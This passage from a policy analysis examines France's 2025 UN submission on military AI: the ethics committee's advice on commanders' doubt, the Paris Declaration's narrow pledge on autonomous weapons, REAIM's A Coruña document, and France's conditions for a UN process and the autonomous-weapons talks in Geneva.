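The most useful advice that France dropped concerns doubt. The Committee says that commanders may rely on experience, intuition or a conversation with their staff, and may decide differently from the machine. It wants the armed forces to recognise commanders' doubts as legitimate, and expects a commander who is unsure to check further whenever possible. France's submission keeps the right to set an output aside but omits this defence of the person who does so. An officer who wrongly rejects a recommendation will have to explain herself, while one who follows it can point to a certified system. If superiors treat doubt as a failing, few officers will use their right to set an output aside.

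The submission omits two other safeguards the Committee wanted. One was for soldiers to keep practising basic skills so that they could fight without AI. The other was for people who make decisions at lower levels to report them to a higher authority. These reports would give investigators a starting point, though not a full record of why someone approved a strike.

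## What did France want internationally, and what has followed?

The Defence Ethics Committee supplied most of the wording in Part II of the full submission, but the one explicit limit there on autonomous weapons comes from the Paris Declaration, which France had promoted two months earlier. In Part III, which is about diplomacy, France says where states should discuss military AI, when they should start and how they should make decisions.

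### The Paris Declaration

France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was mainly about civilian AI, but France also used it to publish the declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. On the first afternoon, the armed forces ministry held "Military Talks" at the École Militaire for officers, manufacturers, diplomats and researchers. The ministry's programme, *AI Action Summit*, lists round tables on testing AI models, developing military AI, "frugal" AI that needs little power or computing, and the most advanced models, with an industrial exhibition during the breaks.

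France reused the programme's introduction in its submission. The ministry's phrases "unprecedented opportunities" and "legitimate concerns" reappear in French in the text France sent to the UN in April, as does its line about exploiting AI's potential fully while developing it responsibly. In a passage on frugal AI, France also recommends using AI only when necessary, making systems more resilient and controlling costs.

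Tilenni (2025), in *Paris AI Action Summit*, reports from the discussions in Paris that the line between what AI suggests to intelligence staff and what it decides in a command system is blurring, which makes human control harder to maintain. The declaration's main pledge does not address that problem.

Sources give slightly different counts of the countries that support the Paris Declaration. HCSS, a Dutch think tank whose analyst Sofia Romansky spoke at the Military Talks, counted 26 "primarily European states". The EU (2025) gave 27 in a statement to the OSCE, a European security organisation, on 26 February, and France wrote 28 in April. Late endorsements would explain the increase, although none of the three sources names the countries. The EU's figure doesn't show that the supporters are its 27 member states. In its own reply to the UN, the EU (2025) says that all its members endorsed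 the REAIM documents of 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't name the Paris Declaration.

Support was limited on any count. The summit's general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI had 60 signatories, including China and India, according to HCSS.

### What the pledge covers

The countries that support the declaration pledge not to let an autonomous weapon make a life-and-death decision while it operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The wording makes this a narrow pledge. Because of "completely", it doesn't cover a weapon that people control in any real way, for instance by setting the area it searches. Because of "and", a government could argue that a weapon nobody can recall is still acceptable if a named officer launched it on orders. The pledge is also limited to life-and-death decisions, and attacks on empty vehicles or radar stations don't involve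 any, at least not directly.

The Paris pledge is also narrower than France's own policy. The ban France proposed in 2024 also covers inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons, even if a commander controls them. The EU's February statement calls on states not to "develop, produce or use" systems that cannot comply with international law. The pledge, as France reports it, is only about authorising a decision, so a country could keep it and still build such a weapon for export.

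The pledge therefore leaves partially autonomous weapons and decision support to other rules. A weapon whose supervisor has only a second or two to press a stop button is harder to classify. It is not completely outside human control, but the supervisor may never make a real decision.

France defended this threshold in its 2024 submission on LAWS. It argued that policies and measures throughout a system's life can ensure sufficient human control of a partially autonomous weapon, but not of a fully autonomous one. It also pointed out that autonomy covers everything from holding an altitude to choosing and engaging a target. This is a sound objection to banning all autonomy, which would include autopilots, but a weaker defence of the threshold, because states could restrict autonomy in selecting human targets and still allow autopilots.

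Two campaigning organisations object to practices that would not breach the Paris pledge, though neither was writing about the pledge itself. In a statement on REAIM, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations, objects to weapons and other military tools that treat people as mere data in decisions to kill. That would include targeting software even when an officer approves each strike. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, is concerned about the use of large language models to generate and rank targets. It argues that armed forces working at such speed and scale, and with unreliable data, do not respect the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and arguably cannot.

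Romansky's criticism is milder. She says that the summit's documents contain no concrete and immediate governance measures, but show that several important countries remain committed to responsible AI. The pledge should also partly reassure the French deputies who worry about a retreat from France's refusal of fully autonomous weapons, but it does not cover the weapons that armies are likely to buy in the next few years.

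### REAIM as a source of principles

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. Companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments, and states choose whether to endorse the resulting documents.

In the full submission, France says that REAIM has contributed significantly "in an ad hoc format" to the understanding of principles for military AI, and that a UN process should build on its discussions. REAIM would thus develop ideas for all states to consider at the UN. France does not suggest that REAIM could replace a UN process.

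Some governments will not welcome ideas from that workshop. UNODA's summary of the replies records a concern that initiatives outside the UN do not take account of all states' views and could undermine more inclusive work. Several states also opposed the concept of norms and principles for "responsible" development and use because it lacked consensus. France built all of Part II around "responsible AI", so it would have to persuade these states to accept the term before they considered its proposals.

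The third REAIM summit, originally planned for September 2025, took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. France endorsed the outcome document, *Pathways to Action*. The Spanish government's list of endorsing states, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes France and 44 others, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. France's endorsement is consistent with its submission, as is REAIM's description of itself in the document as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement parallel initiatives.

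The A Coruña text recommends testing "against requirements proportionate to intended benefits and risks" and tying systems to defined use cases for which they have been tested and validated. France's submission contains both ideas in nearly the same words. The A Coruña text also calls for a training phase before operational use, as France did, and lists fatigue and training among the factors that determine how much human involvement is appropriate. REAIM does not say who proposed these passages, but France is a plausible source. If it was the source, some phrases took about a year to get from an advisory committee in Paris into a text that 45 governments support.

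In several places the A Coruña document is more demanding than France's submission. It says that states and individuals bear legal and ethical responsibility "rather than machines and algorithms", which is close to the sentence from the Defence Ethics Committee's advice that France had left out. It calls for audit trails throughout a system's life and suggests digital forensics and clear procedures for investigating operations afterwards. France had asked operators to report errors so that engineers could retrain a system. Investigators need more than that, because an error report may show that a model mistook a tractor for a launcher without showing what the officer saw on the screen or how long she looked at it.

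The document's recommendations are still voluntary, so a state that endorsed it but kept no audit trail would not break any legal obligation. The document addresses "all stakeholders, as applicable", and many of its verbs are "encourage", "consider" and "promote".

### France's conditions for a UN process

France wants a dedicated UN process on military AI, in a framework that applies to everyone. It suggests that the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security and includes all UN members, might be an appropriate place for it. France also says industry should be involved, so that the discussions stay realistic and do not harm innovation, and because taking part would encourage companies to accept responsibility for what they make.

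France's priority for the UN process is to work out how armed forces can apply existing law, above all IHL, rather than to create new law. States would discuss guiding principles, such as those in Part II of the submission, and each would then implement them voluntarily. The process would help by building a "toolbox", for example by letting states exchange good practice on certification and legal review. France also wants measures to build confidence and reduce risk, but gives no examples in this part of the submission.

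The table sets France's position beside the other views in paragraphs 46 and 50 to 54 of the UN report.

| Question | France, full submission | Other states' views |
|---|---|---|
| Where? | Possibly the First Committee | The GGE, the Disarmament Commission, the Conference on Disarmament or the Security Council |
| A new process? | Yes, once the GGE's current mandate has ended | Yes, for example an open-ended working group; or not at this time |
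| What about LAWS? | The GGE keeps the subject | Any discussion of military AI should include LAWS |
| What result? | Voluntary principles for applying existing law | A binding framework; no new legal measures for now; or principles that could later become law |
| How to decide? | By consensus | By consensus, in the one view recorded |

France is near the middle on most of these questions. Its position on the forum is easy to defend, because only parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons belong to the GGE, and the group's mandate is limited to LAWS. France's complaint about fragmentation is harder to take at face value. It warns that competing discussions may produce contradictory results and wants a single framework, but it had issued a declaration of its own in February.

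France's most consequential condition is consensus. It calls the participation of states that develop and use military AI an "absolute necessity" and wants decision-making rules that take account of the various positions and secure consensus. There is a serious reason for this, since principles that the main military powers reject will not change how those powers fight. But the General Assembly can normally decide by majority, which is part of its appeal to states frustrated with the talks in Geneva. France would bring the subject to a universal forum but keep the rule that lets one or a few governments block an agreement. The submission does not consider what to do if a major power takes part only to prevent a result.

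France's condition on timing also conflicted with the Secretary-General's recommendation that states take concrete steps towards a dedicated process during the Assembly's 80th session, which ran until September 2026. France wanted no new process to begin before the GGE's mandate ended later that year, and wanted the new process to take account of the group's results, because LAWS are a central part of the subject. Governments that disliked the direction of the Geneva talks could have used a second forum as an excuse to hold back in the first.

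### Resolution 80/58 and the exchanges in Geneva

The General Assembly's next resolution on military AI, 80/58, partly followed the Secretary-General's recommendation without breaching France's condition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, list France among the resolution's co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. On the same day, France voted against resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command.

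In the resolution, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. They were open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, researchers, civil society and industry. Participants were to share views on the Secretary-General's conclusions, not to negotiate. Bruun and colleagues consider the decision a possible step towards a dedicated process. France could support it without contradicting its position, since three days of talks are not yet such a process and France had asked for industry to be included. Meeting in Geneva also suited France's concern about duplication. Bruun and colleagues note that diplomats there already know the debate on autonomous weapons and may be better placed to keep the two subjects complementary.

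The vote was less encouraging for France's hope of including every major military power in the process. Two states had opposed the 2024 resolution, but five voted against its successor: the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. If the process needs consensus, at least three countries with advanced armed forces may block it.

### The GGE and the review conference

In its submission, France made the success of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems a priority. The group's mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument on these weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a "rolling text" that he updated as states discussed it.

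Some of the group's arguments about definitions also affect any future process on military AI. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the working description of LAWS to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states thought that selection already includes identification, and that adding "identify" could make the group's scope too narrow. A narrower description would leave more weapons to another forum. France says the two processes should complement each other, but that depends on a boundary between them that states have not agreed on.

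France's conduct in Geneva on human control closely matches its submission. In August 2025 it joined ten other European states in a working paper on the "human element". Bruun and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the view that the human involvement the law requires depends on context. Most states came to support a similar formula, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross said that IHL already implicitly requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance. France's submission describes human control as indispensable for meeting legal obligations, which is closer to the first view, though France does not say that control is itself a legal duty.

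In its April 2025 submission, France asked only that the GGE continue under a new mandate. In September, it was one of 42 states that declared themselves ready to move towards negotiating an instrument within the Convention, based on the rolling text. The September statement is consistent with both the submission and France's 2024 proposal for a new protocol, but it publicly committed France to more than further discussion.

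The Convention's 128 parties did not open negotiations at its review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 20 November 2026. *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), had earlier presented the conference as a choice about whether to open them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the parties will continue talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and says the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding.

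France therefore got the continuation it had asked for in April 2025, but not the move to negotiations it had supported that September. The outcome also shows how its condition on consensus could hinder a process on military AI, where the same governments would take part and the range of useful, profitable systems is much wider.

In its submission, France asked states to wait until the GGE's "current" mandate ended before starting a dedicated process on military AI, so that request no longer applies from 2027. But France wanted to wait to protect the talks on LAWS, and those talks now run until 2028. If France asks for another delay on the same grounds, the military AI that the GGE does not cover will go without a dedicated UN process for at least two more years.
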